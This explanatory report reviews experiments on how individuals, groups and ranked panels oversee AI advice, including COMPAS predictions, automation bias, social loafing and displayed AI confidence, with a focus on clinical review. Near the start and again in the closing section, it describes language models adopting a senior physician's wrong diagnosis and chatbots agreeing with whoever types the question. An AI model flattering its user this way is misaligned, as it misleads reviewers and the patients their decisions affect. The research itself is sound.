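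A nurse who brings an AI's score to a physician may have to defend it. At a hospital using a tool called Sepsis Watch, specially assigned nurses contacted emergency physicians about patients the tool had flagged. Interviews in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* show that physicians sometimes asked the nurses to explain the risk score, although the tool gave no explanation. A nurse who can't explain the score is in a weak position if the physician disagrees with it. Some physicians also feared that the programme would make them more liable for how they treated sepsis.

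The CONCERN system instead starts from nurses' worries. Nurses often record these in comments that other staff rarely read, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. CONCERN looks for signs of worry in the patient's electronic record and shows them to the whole care team. AACN's *Clinical Voices July 2025* (2025), a newsletter for critical care nurses, relays a report from Columbia University that CONCERN predicts decline up to two days earlier than traditional systems and reduces deaths. It could get a nurse's doubt to a physician even if she never says it aloud. But it shows only a general level of concern, while Hart needed someone to know specifically about a catheter.

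An AI's support for the senior side may also partly reflect what the senior clinician told it. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) gave language models a physician's wrong diagnosis. The models usually didn't adopt the error, but they were more likely to when the physician was senior. With an attending physician, the US equivalent of a consultant, they adopted it in about 8% to 10% of cases. If the head of department tells a chatbot who she is and what she thinks before asking for its opinion, its agreement is weaker evidence than the trainee may suppose, so he would have good reason to ask what she typed.

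## Experiments comparing groups and individuals who receive AI advice

A panel only helps if it rejects more wrong AI outputs than one person would. Experimenters can test this by giving the same cases and the same AI advice to individuals and to groups. Two experiments did this. In one, groups followed wrong advice more often than individuals did, and in the other they followed it less often.

### Predicting who will reoffend

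Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants in Florida and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Each profile was shown with a prediction from COMPAS, an older commercial risk-scoring tool that several US states have used.

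Of these participants, 93 worked alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, 49 with three members and 43 with two, and discussed each case in an online chatroom until everyone chose the same answer. All participants first practised on eight defendants and were told the actual outcome after each one. COMPAS was wrong about three of the eight, so participants had seen that it could make mistakes. They then judged six more defendants without feedback and received a 40-cent bonus for each correct prediction.

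| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. Groups over-relied more and under-relied less, so they agreed with COMPAS more often whether or not it was right. They were no better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. Groups accepted right predictions 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 10 points for individuals.

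Accuracy hardly changed because COMPAS was right on only 57% of the defendants in the pool the researchers drew from. At these rates, groups give 13 more correct answers than individuals for every 100 right predictions and 15 fewer for every 100 wrong ones, so they are more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. If the AI were right in 950 of 1,000 cases, groups would mistakenly override it 228 times, compared with about 350 for individuals, but would catch only 16 of its 50 errors, compared with 23 or 24. Groups would therefore be a worse choice than individuals for a panel whose main purpose is to catch rare, serious errors. People would probably treat a better AI differently, though, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

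The task was also hard for individuals. In a pilot study, people who judged the same defendants without COMPAS were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect groups to do better than individuals.

The random assignment was imperfect because 22 of the 93 individuals had been due to join a group but found no partners within five minutes, and many of the pairs were trios that had lost a member. But the two sets of participants did equally well in practice, so these changes probably don't explain the result.

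### How COMPAS won arguments

Chiang and colleagues read the chat logs to see how groups used the prediction. Many discussions began with it. One participant's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction", and others opened with a short summary of the case that included the prediction. The software encouraged this, because a "risk analysis bot" started each chatroom by repeating the prediction.

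Other participants formed their own view and then cited COMPAS in support. One argued that a defendant had been "squeaky clean for 42 years" and added that the machine agreed. This is a mild form of AI endorsement, since it gives one side of an argument extra support from a source the group cannot cross-examine.

Groups also used COMPAS to settle disagreements. In one group, a participant thought that a man who had stolen a car would possibly reoffend, and another thought he would not. The third had seen merit in the first view, but proposed going with the machine since they could not agree. The first participant then said he or she was unsure and would go along with the others. Nobody in this exchange had found a reason to believe COMPAS, but they needed an answer to move on, and using its answer meant that neither side had to give in to the other.

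Siding with the AI when members disagree could produce both the groups' higher over-reliance and their lower under-reliance. Suppose every group were a pair, and each member independently leaned towards a wrong AI prediction 53% of the time, as individuals did. Both members would lean towards it in 28% of cases, and they would disagree in 50%. To reach the 68% observed in groups, the pairs would have to side with the AI in about four-fifths of their disagreements. The same calculation for right predictions also gives about four-fifths.

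That is only a possible explanation. More than half of the groups had three members, and Chiang and colleagues did not count how often groups used COMPAS in each way or record what members thought before the discussion. Some groups never mentioned the prediction. The researchers also suggest that starting from the machine's answer may have anchored the discussion, and that members who kept reminding the others of it may have made disagreement feel awkward.

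Tie-breaking matters for oversight because it changes what happens after a disagreement. Disagreements in breast screening lead to arbitration, but in these groups they often seem to have ended the review in the AI's favour.

### One firm dissenter

Group members who correctly rejected a wrong COMPAS prediction rated their confidence at 4.09 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same. People working alone became noticeably less confident when they disagreed with COMPAS, but group members did not show a similar drop. Agreement from colleagues may offset the effect of disagreeing with the AI.

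Alternatively, groups may have been more confident because the errors they rejected were more obvious. They rejected only 32% of the wrong predictions, while individuals rejected 47%. The difference in confidence was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Chiang and colleagues conjecture that whether a group follows the AI depends on how strongly its members disagree with it. If members' opinions are weak and differ, the group follows the AI. If one member is sure that the AI is wrong, the group follows that member and feels confident in its decision. In one chat, a participant thought that a case could go either way and noted that the AI had predicted the defendant would reoffend. A second disagreed with the AI because it was only the defendant's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile. The other two immediately agreed.

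The second participant sounded sure but also gave a reason that the others could check against the profile, so the chat can't show whether confidence or evidence persuaded them. The results also don't show how many firm dissenters gave in, because nobody recorded their views beforehand. If the conjecture is right, a group would follow a confident but mistaken objection just as readily.

In 13 groups, members had weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge in opposing ways in an earlier test. These groups agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, the same as individuals, while the other 79 groups agreed 75% of the time. The 13 groups were no more accurate despite agreeing with the AI less often. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into so few groups.

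They also asked participants to divide the credit or blame for each decision. When both COMPAS and the final answer were right, group members gave COMPAS more credit, and themselves less, than individuals did. When the final answer was wrong, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed COMPAS. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that groups followed COMPAS so that they could blame it for mistakes.

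### Student teams that resisted wrong answers

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students in Milan. Some worked alone and others in teams of four, in the same room. The AI looked like ChatGPT but was a mock-up with scripted answers and explanations. It gave 13 right answers and six wrong ones. The researchers put all the wrong ones after the ninth puzzle so that students would first learn to trust it.

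Every student first privately recorded an answer to each puzzle. Students working alone then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide. They got 69% of the puzzles right, about the same as the AI's 68%. The teams got between 75% and 79% right.

Natali and colleagues also measured automation bias, which they define as switching from a correct first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Teams did this significantly less often than individuals. The opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice, was about equally common in both. If the finding holds, teams resisted bad advice better than individuals without rejecting more good advice, as an oversight panel should.

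The evidence is limited. The paper reports six teams, but its statistics fit seven. Seven teams would have seen 42 wrong answers in total, and teams were initially right on just over half of all puzzles, so the result probably rests on about twenty team decisions. Chiang's groups faced roughly 240 wrong predictions. The teams' lead in overall accuracy is also uncertain. Even if each answer is treated as separate evidence, which overstates the evidence because the same few teams gave all the answers, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

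### Whether to discuss the case before seeing the AI's answer

Natali's teams each followed one of two procedures. In some teams, members wrote down their private answers, saw the AI's answer, and then had two minutes to discuss it. The other teams talked for one minute, agreed on a team answer, saw the AI's answer, and had one more minute to reconsider.

A panel that deliberates before seeing the AI's answer should be harder to anchor, because its members have already committed to a view. Natali and colleagues report that teams that did this relied less on the AI. They were misled less often but also ignored good advice more often. Their final accuracy was 75%, against 79% for the teams that saw the AI's answer first, a difference of less than one puzzle per team. The teams that deliberated first had also started from worse private answers, so they improved slightly more (by 25 percentage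 points against 21). With three or four teams in each group, neither comparison can establish which order is better.

Teams that talked first also had only half as long to consider the AI's advice, which could explain why they used it less. Natali and colleagues suspect that early discussion made people less willing to change their opinions, but a team with 60 seconds left might ignore good advice because it doesn't have time to check it. Giving both sets of teams the same time with the advice would separate the two explanations.

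The researchers counted errors at each stage for the teams that deliberated before seeing the AI's advice. Members' private answers, combined with more weight for confident members, contained 38 errors in 76 attempts. The teams made 32 errors after discussion, and 19 after receiving the AI's advice and discussing further. Most of the improvement in these teams therefore came after the AI's answer appeared, although Natali and colleagues conclude that talking to peers boosts performance the most.

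In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) used a similar sequence with 128 pairs of online participants. Each person privately chose the travel route they thought was best out of ten, and then the pair discussed their choices. An AI then recommended a route, and the pair had another discussion. The AI was wrong on one of every three tasks. Some pairs had exact information about conditions such as traffic and weather, while others had only ranges or probabilities.

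With exact information, individuals initially chose the correct route 87% of the time, and pairs' final choices were correct 91% of the time. Even if these pairs were right every time the AI was right, they must have chosen the correct route in at least 73% of the cases where the AI was wrong. With uncertain information, accuracy rose from 45% to only 51% after pairs made their final choices. These pairs agreed with the AI 43% of the time, so they accepted at most about 65% of its correct recommendations.

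Uncertainty therefore made these pairs reject the AI more, whereas Chiang's groups seemed to rely on it when they were unsure. One difference is that the pairs had made their own choices and discussed them before they saw the AI's advice. If early commitment is the reason, it protects a panel from wrong advice but also makes it reject some right advice. The experiment cannot confirm this because it had no pairs that saw the AI first and no individuals who worked alone throughout.

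### Why the results clash

The tasks differed in how easily one member could show the others that the AI was wrong. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can usually show why the answer works, so one person who sees the AI's mistake may be enough. Members of Chiang's groups couldn't prove whether a stranger would reoffend. They could only point to features of the profile, which the others could reasonably weigh differently. The pairs planning routes fit this pattern, since they did well against wrong advice when they had exact figures to check. The trainee in the lung case falls in between, because he can put the older scan on the screen, but it doesn't prove that the spot is cancer.

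The two studies also counted different outcomes. Chiang and colleagues counted any final answer that matched a wrong prediction as over-reliance, including answers that people would have given without COMPAS. Natali and colleagues counted only switches from right to wrong. A team that started wrong and stayed wrong after the AI gave the same wrong answer would raise the first measure but not the second. Groups could in principle do worse than individuals on one measure and better on the other.

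Writing private first answers may also have helped the student teams. When four people each write an answer before the discussion, it is more likely that one of them will contradict the AI. Chiang's participants saw COMPAS's output before they had formed any view, so their opinions were less likely to be independent. But Natali's lone students also wrote a first answer, so this can explain the teams' advantage only if written answers help a group more than they help one person.

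The studies also gave participants different incentives to finish quickly. Natali's teams had a fixed period for each puzzle and gained nothing by finishing early. Chiang's participants earned the same for a case however long they argued and could not continue until everyone agreed, which made accepting the AI's advice an attractive way to end the discussion. Chiang's groups were also smaller. A pair has no majority to settle a disagreement, so it needs another tie-breaker more often than a larger panel does.

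Chiang's result rests on much more data than Natali's, but its participants knew little about the task and had a poor tool. It is the better guide to panels that must reach consensus on hard predictions. Natali's result is plausible for decisions where a reviewer can demonstrate an error, but it needs a far larger experiment to support it.

The groups in these experiments couldn't question the AI about its advice. COMPAS gave only a prediction, and the fake chatbot showed one prepared explanation. A current language model can argue for its answer or change it when challenged, and either could affect how a group settles a disagreement. The Finnish trauma trial did use a real chatbot, and its student teams talked less when they had it, but nobody in the trial worked alone. A more accurate model would also leave a panel with fewer errors to catch, and most of those might be hard to demonstrate.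 Even puzzle-like tasks would then resemble predicting reoffending in this respect.

### Two people watching one automated monitor

Aviation researchers asked whether a second person helps long before chatbots existed. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simplified flight simulator, 48 of them alone and 96 in crews of two. The study later appeared in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

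The students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and gave instructions, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member did not significantly change either number.

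If two people had checked independently and either could have prevented a mistake, the benefit should have been large. Two people who each obey 54% of wrong instructions would together let through only 29%, or fewer than two of the six. With 48 crews and 48 solo students, the experiment was big enough to detect a reduction of about one error, so it would probably have revealed an improvement of this size, though it could have missed a smaller one.

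The crews' division of labour helps to explain the result. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot was supposed to help monitor the display and solve 75 multiplication problems. A co-pilot busy with the problems may have missed an error. One who saw it had to tell the pilot quickly, because the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Skitka counted errors but not remarks, so the study cannot show whether co-pilots missed the errors, saw them but stayed silent, or warned pilots who ignored them.

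Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reliably help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Explaining the two typical errors and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed, where no alert gave them a reason to look.

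The participants were students, not professional pilots. NASA researchers ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots, and Skitka reports that those crews still made both kinds of error. But the simulation didn't test pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether a second professional helps.

### Less effort when someone else is checking

Social loafing is the tendency of people to try less hard in a group than they would alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

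*Redundant Automation Monitoring* compared people who supervised an automated system alone with people who had a partner responsible for the same task. Those with a partner cross-checked the automation less and found 25% fewer of its failures. Even when the researchers combined what both partners found, the teams did no better than people working alone.

A 25% drop in the share of failures each person finds would not normally cancel out the benefit of a second person. If one person working alone finds half of the failures, two people who each find 37.5% should together find 61%, if their misses are unrelated. The advantage disappears only if a lone person finds nearly nine in ten. So either the people working alone found almost all the failures, or the partners tended to miss the same ones. In the second case, a panel loses the benefit of a second person both because its members look less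 carefully and because they overlook the same failures.

Loafing largely disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the teams found more failures than individuals did. This suggests that people check less carefully when nobody can trace a miss to them, not merely because a colleague is present. If a panel records only its joint decision, nobody can tell which members missed an error. Logging each member's decision separately would help only if someone later compared each entry with the correct answer and told the reviewers the results.

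*Lean back or lean in?*, a study of inspection work at the Technical University of Berlin, tested whether people also loaf when their partner is a robot. According to Gizmodo, people inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects if they believed that a competent robot had already examined the boards. Reviewers of AI outputs are in a similar position, since the machine has always looked first. Adding a human colleague could then give each reviewer a second reason to put in less effort.

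### Equals and strangers

Most participants in these experiments had no boss in their group. Chiang's participants were anonymous, chose cartoon animals to represent themselves and expected never to meet again. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju also paired people online, but gave them three minutes of icebreaker questions first. Natali's teams were students on the same degree course, and the researchers did not account for any informal leaders. Skitka came closest to creating a hierarchy by naming one student pilot and the other co-pilot, but the roles were assigned at random and carried no power outside the laboratory.

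The experiments therefore measure how people decide together without the fear, deference or career worries that come with rank. Groups sometimes gave in to the AI anyway, so treating panel members as equals is not enough to prevent this.

Differences in rank could make a panel rely on the AI either less or more. A head of department can settle a disagreement herself, so her panel may need the AI less to break ties. But if she has already sided with the AI, a junior member who might have dissented firmly among strangers must oppose both of them and has much more to lose. Only experiments that give group members different ranks can show which effect is stronger.

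## Experiments on displayed confidence and on AI agreement with one reviewer

When two reviewers disagree and neither can prove the other wrong, they often go with whoever seems more confident. This works if the more confident person is usually right. Psychologists first tested this habit on pairs of people without AI. Later experiments measured how an AI's displayed confidence changes people's own confidence, and what happens when an AI and a colleague agree or disagree.

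### Pairs who share how sure they are

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two very brief displays of six striped patches each. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person decided alone which display contained it. If the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then learned whether it was right.

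The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how sharply their answers responded to small differences in contrast. In 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivity, the pair did better than its better member. This benefit disappeared in another experiment, where people could share their choices but not talk. It remained in a third, where they could talk but never learned the right answers. The pairs therefore needed to discuss how sure they were each time, but did not need a record of who had been right before.

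A simple rule fits these results. Suppose each person turns their impression into a number. Its sign shows which option they favour, and its size shows how strong the impression is compared with the random noise in that person's own perception. The pair adds the two numbers and picks the option that the sum favours. If the members' sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

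Two equally sensitive people are together about 1.4 times as sensitive as either alone. But if one member has less than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the other's sensitivity, the pair does worse than its better member would alone. This is because the rule gives equally strong impressions equal weight, and a person who can see almost nothing will still have some strong impressions by chance.

In the lung case, suppose the trainee's evidence for overriding the AI has a strength of 1.0 and the head of department's evidence for accepting its output has a strength of 1.5. The sum favours accepting by 0.5. Suppose also that the head is only 30% as good as the trainee at reading this kind of scan. The best rule would multiply each number by that person's relative sensitivity before adding them, which gives 1.0 for overriding and 0.45 for accepting. If the AI is wrong, the head's greater confidence has led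 the panel to accept the error, even though the trainee's weaker impression was better evidence.

Over many cases, the damage is smaller than this example suggests. If he is right 84% of the time alone and she is right 62%, the pair is right 82% of the time under the simple rule and would be right 85% of the time with ideal weights. Two people as accurate as he is would be right 92% of the time.

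Bahrami and colleagues created unequal pairs by secretly adding noise to one person's display. On average, these pairs did no better than their better member, and most of those below the 41% limit did worse. The noise varied from trial to trial, so nobody could learn whom to trust. The research review *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports the same loss even when the noise always affected the same person.

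Each display lasted only 85 milliseconds, so participants could tell each other little beyond how confident they were. Confidence should matter most on panels where a reviewer can offer only an impression.

### Equal weight for unequal partners

Pairs could avoid the loss by discounting the weaker member's opinion, but people find this hard. *Making better decisions in groups*, another review, describes an "equality bias": small groups tend to give every opinion the same weight regardless of ability. The bias appeared in experiments in Denmark, Iran and China, even when participants had explicit feedback about the gap in their abilities or could earn money for joint accuracy. The review suggests that equal weighting may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for hard decisions. It also reports that group members match each other's outward confidence, which makes differences in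 ability harder to see.

The members of these pairs were equal in rank. Members of a panel with ranks probably weigh each other's opinions unequally, but the weights may follow job titles instead of skill, as they did when inexperienced pilots assumed that a captain was more capable. Equal weighting might then help a skilled trainee, though it would hurt a panel whose senior members really are much better.

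How people express confidence also matters. According to the review of metacognition, unequal pairs no longer did worse than their better member when they used a non-verbal confidence system supplied by the researchers. But similar pairs gained less from this system than from free conversation. People seem to convey more by talking than by giving a number, including some misleading information.

### How an AI's confidence changes people's own

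Many AI systems display a confidence percentage beside each output. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this number affects people's confidence in their own judgment. They asked 270 online participants to predict from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, which closely matched its average displayed confidence of 80.4%. The participants were right about 64% of the time.

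While the AI was present, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. The gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations and was still about 0.3 smaller after the AI was removed. When participants learned after every profile whether they had been right, the gap shrank less, and after the AI was removed it was no longer clearly different from its starting size.

Moving towards the AI's confidence made most participants' confidence less accurate. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were already too confident for their own accuracy but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% made them more overconfident. After seeing its advice, participants moved even closer to its confidence. Their average confidence was within 3 percentage points of the AI's for their final decisions, compared with 8 points for their first answers.

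In the experiment, more accurate participants were slightly more confident before they worked with the AI (a correlation of 0.17), and this link almost vanished afterwards. If this carries over to panels, three reviewers who use the same AI for months could end up equally confident whatever their skill, and they could no longer use each other's confidence to judge who is right. Not much was lost in the experiment, though, because a correlation of 0.17 means that confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy.

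Participants always answered each question before they saw the AI's answer to it. Recording private answers first, as Natali's student teams did, may therefore keep the AI from influencing a reviewer's answer, but the AI may still influence how sure the reviewer sounds.

The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so a rise in confidence from practice would also look like convergence toward the AI's confidence. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice would not explain. But people who score unusually high on one measurement often score closer to the average on the next.

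A confident AI does not necessarily make people more deferential. Among participants who made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, those whose confidence least matched their accuracy rejected more of its correct advice and accepted less of its wrong advice. Li and colleagues think that people picked up confidence from the AI and so stuck with their own answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on AI. On a panel, a reviewer could absorb an AI's confidence over hundreds of cases and then argue more confidently against the AI or a colleague.

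### When the AI is overconfident

Many AI systems are more confident than their accuracy justifies. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Each of 200 participants watched moving dots for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, and judged from the AI's displayed confidence whether the answer was right. Both colours had the same number of dots, so confidence was the only useful clue. The researchers set the AI to be right half the time.

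In the first ten rounds, participants accepted 62% of an overconfident AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% when the researchers had not raised its displayed confidence. By the last ten of the 50 rounds, the figures were 19% and 18%. Participants had learned that when the overconfident AI displayed 70% confidence, its answer might well be wrong.

They learned this with immediate feedback every round, which few panels get. They also saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds, whereas a panel whose AI errs in 5% of cases would need about 500 cases to see as many, and would have to find out about each error. The pattern was also unusually clear, because someone who understood the AI's confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Other patterns were harder to learn, and 44% of participants failed to adapt when high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong.

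In experiments reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), when an AI displayed too little confidence, people rejected more of its advice and the advice improved their accuracy less.

Chatbots also convey confidence through the length and fluency of their answers. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations made users more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who repeats such an explanation to a panel may sound as if they have worked through the case.

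### A second opinion on the AI's advice

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied what happens when a person sees both an AI's advice and someone else's opinion. In their first experiment, 428 online participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave advice on every review and was correct on 15. Some participants also saw a second opinion from an earlier participant who had judged the review without the AI. The researchers chose these earlier participants so that they agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

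Second opinions made people follow the AI less. Over-reliance fell, under-reliance rose, and accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers also analysed what happened when the peer agreed or disagreed with the AI on a particular review. The table shows what their regression implies for a typical participant and review, with ranges covering the three kinds of peer.

| | No second opinion | Peer agreed with the AI | Peer disagreed with the AI |
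|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87% | 83–84% | 67–73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 79% | 64–71% | 49–59% |

A peer's disagreement raised correct overrides from 21% to between 41% and 51%, and mistaken ones from 13% to between 27% and 33%. It made people more willing to reject the AI but not much better at choosing when to do so.

People followed wrong AI advice somewhat less when a peer endorsed it than when they saw the advice alone. But those who saw the advice alone were a separate group who never saw second opinions. Participants in the other groups had watched peers contradict the AI on other reviews, and may have trusted it less throughout. Within those groups, people still followed the AI more when the peer agreed than when the peer disagreed. A colleague's agreement may therefore do harm mainly by replacing a disagreement that would have made people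 reconsider.

In a second experiment, with 516 participants, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinion came from another AI. The stated source made little difference, which suggests that people responded to the disagreement itself. But nobody in the experiment had any standing, and a one-word verdict from an anonymous stranger is much easier to ignore than the opinion of a head of department.

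A third experiment let 336 people ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Having the option still increased under-reliance, and the fall in over-reliance was no longer statistically significant. When the available peers usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance among people who asked at least once. This analysis was exploratory, and the people who chose to ask may have been more careful to begin with.

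### Unanimous AIs and a single dissenter

A person can also face several AIs that agree with each other. In the experiments in *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave a total of 348 participants advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They gave an initial answer, read each AI's answer and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

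People made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one in two of the three tasks, and five AIs did not improve accuracy further. The level of agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect on whether people followed them. The table covers people who saw three AIs and initially disagreed with the majority of them.

| Task | Kept a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept a right answer when two of three were wrong | Gave up a wrong answer when all three were right | Gave up a wrong answer when two of three were right |
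|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When one AI disagreed with the rest, people were much more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. With five AIs, the rate of switching to the majority's answer was lower when one disagreed, falling from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The fall in the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not statistically significant.

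People did not always make better decisions when they switched their answers less. In the reoffending task, people who initially disagreed with the majority of five AIs gave the right final answer 67% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and 37% if one dissented. A three-to-two split seemed to confuse people, and their accuracy did not improve in any of the tasks after they saw one.

Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomise whether the AIs agreed. The AIs agreed more often on some profiles than on others, and they were more accurate when they agreed, so the comparison mixes the effect of dissent with differences between the cases. The researchers interpret the switching as partly due to pressure to conform, but they asked about pressure only once, at the end of the session, so the answers cannot show whether a single dissent relieved it. Some participants said they felt they had to go along with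 the majority, while others said they had simply counted votes.

### When an AI takes one side in a real group

The people in the last two sets of experiments decided alone. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed nine teams of experienced trivia players over 24 matches. Each team of up to three people agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

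With the AIs' help, teams went from 43% correct on their first answers to 82% on their final answers. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% across all their opportunities to adopt a right AI answer.

Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The teams may also have been counting votes, since their own answer had two supporters and the rival answer had one. Counting votes makes more sense in trivia than in a yes-or-no decision, because two trivia players seldom give the same wrong answer by chance. The 64.5% covers only cases where the shared answer was wrong, so it isn't evidence that teams were wrong to value an AI's support in general.

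When an observer of the video recordings identified the two AIs' agreement as the reason a team revised its answer, the team was always right. Teams that cited the AIs' confidence scores were right just 52% of the time. The first result covers only revisions the observer attributed to agreement, so it can hold even though teams gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one.

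The AI in these matches sided with a whole team rather than with one member against another, and the players had no formal ranks. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) included rank in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three people playing seniors and one playing a junior, and told the junior that pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The groups chose a team leader or a contractor in an online chat. Instructions nudged the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one.

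In some discussions, an AI regularly questioned the majority's view, and in some of these it also presented the junior's private arguments as its own. Across the experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a position paper on the experiment, reports that the seniors discounted the AI's messages because they did not come from a human. A junior may gain little from an AI's support if the seniors can dismiss both the AI and the argument.

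The choices had no right answer, so nobody can say whether the seniors should have given way. The AI never backed the seniors. They also outnumbered the junior three to one, so the effect of rank cannot be separated from the effect of numbers. No experiment yet appears to have used cases where the researchers knew the right answer and had an AI back a senior in some groups and a junior in others.

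### Four cases of AI endorsement

An AI can agree with the senior or the junior reviewer, and it can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The available measurements come from different kinds of experiment, and only two of the cases have any evidence from people of unequal rank.

| AI agrees with | AI is | Closest measurement | What can be inferred for a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | Right | A peer's disagreement made people reject more right advice (Lu and colleagues) | Rank may prevent a mistaken override |
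| Senior | Wrong | Most people gave up a right answer when three AIs agreed on a wrong one (Tsuchiya and Baba) | The junior is likely to stay silent or defer |
| Junior | Right | Seniors usually got their way although an AI argued against them, in choices with no right answer (Lee and colleagues) | The junior may speak up more, but uptake is uncertain |
| Junior | Wrong | Two intensive care doctors out of about 32 accepted an unsafe AI dose after a nurse argued for it | A senior who judges first will usually hold firm |

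If the AI and the senior reviewer are both right, a junior reviewer's silence does little harm to that decision, but it can harm the panel later if the junior learns to stay quiet.

A panel is in most danger when the AI and the senior are both wrong, as in the lung case. The figures for unanimous AIs probably underestimate the trainee's difficulty, because those participants could keep their answer without having to tell or persuade anyone. However, the trainee faces one AI and one person, and Lu and colleagues found that a peer's agreement did not make wrong advice more persuasive than it was alone. Nobody has measured how much the senior's authority adds.

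When the AI agrees with the junior and is right, it could make the junior less afraid of seeming incompetent and let the senior change her mind without giving in to a subordinate. Both effects are plausible inferences from how people behave, but neither comes from an experiment that compared juniors with and without an AI's support. Breast screening records, where an AI can agree with one radiologist and not another, provide more direct evidence about uptake.

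The estimate for the last case comes from Festor's simulation, where the doctors had already committed themselves and the doses were extreme. A senior who has not yet formed a view, or who faces a subtler error, may be easier to persuade.

### When it makes sense to defer

Deferring to an accurate AI and an experienced colleague is often sensible. In the earlier example, where the AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, a reviewer doubts 25 wrong outputs and about 48 right ones. Only about a third of the doubts are justified, so a reviewer who assumes a doubt is mistaken will usually be right. The experiments partly support deferring, because AIs were more accurate when they were unanimous and trivia teams that followed two agreeing AIs did well.

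But agreement adds evidence only if neither party influenced the other. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time and all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 93% of the time. If two of them copy the first, it is right only 70% of the time. The AIs in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was probably stronger evidence than copied answers but weaker than independent ones. This is why, in the earlier example with two doctors, it mattered so much whether the senior had copied the AI.

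A head of department and an AI can influence each other. She may see what the AI's output leads her to expect, and a chatbot may repeat an opinion she has given it. The trainee needs to know what each of them looked at, and in what order, before he can decide how much their agreement should count against his own view.

### Chatbots that agree with their user

A chatbot that tends to agree with its user gives some support to almost any opinion. The language models given a physician's wrong diagnosis were more likely to adopt it if the physician was senior. On a panel, this tendency to agree would favour the reviewer who types the question, especially a senior one.

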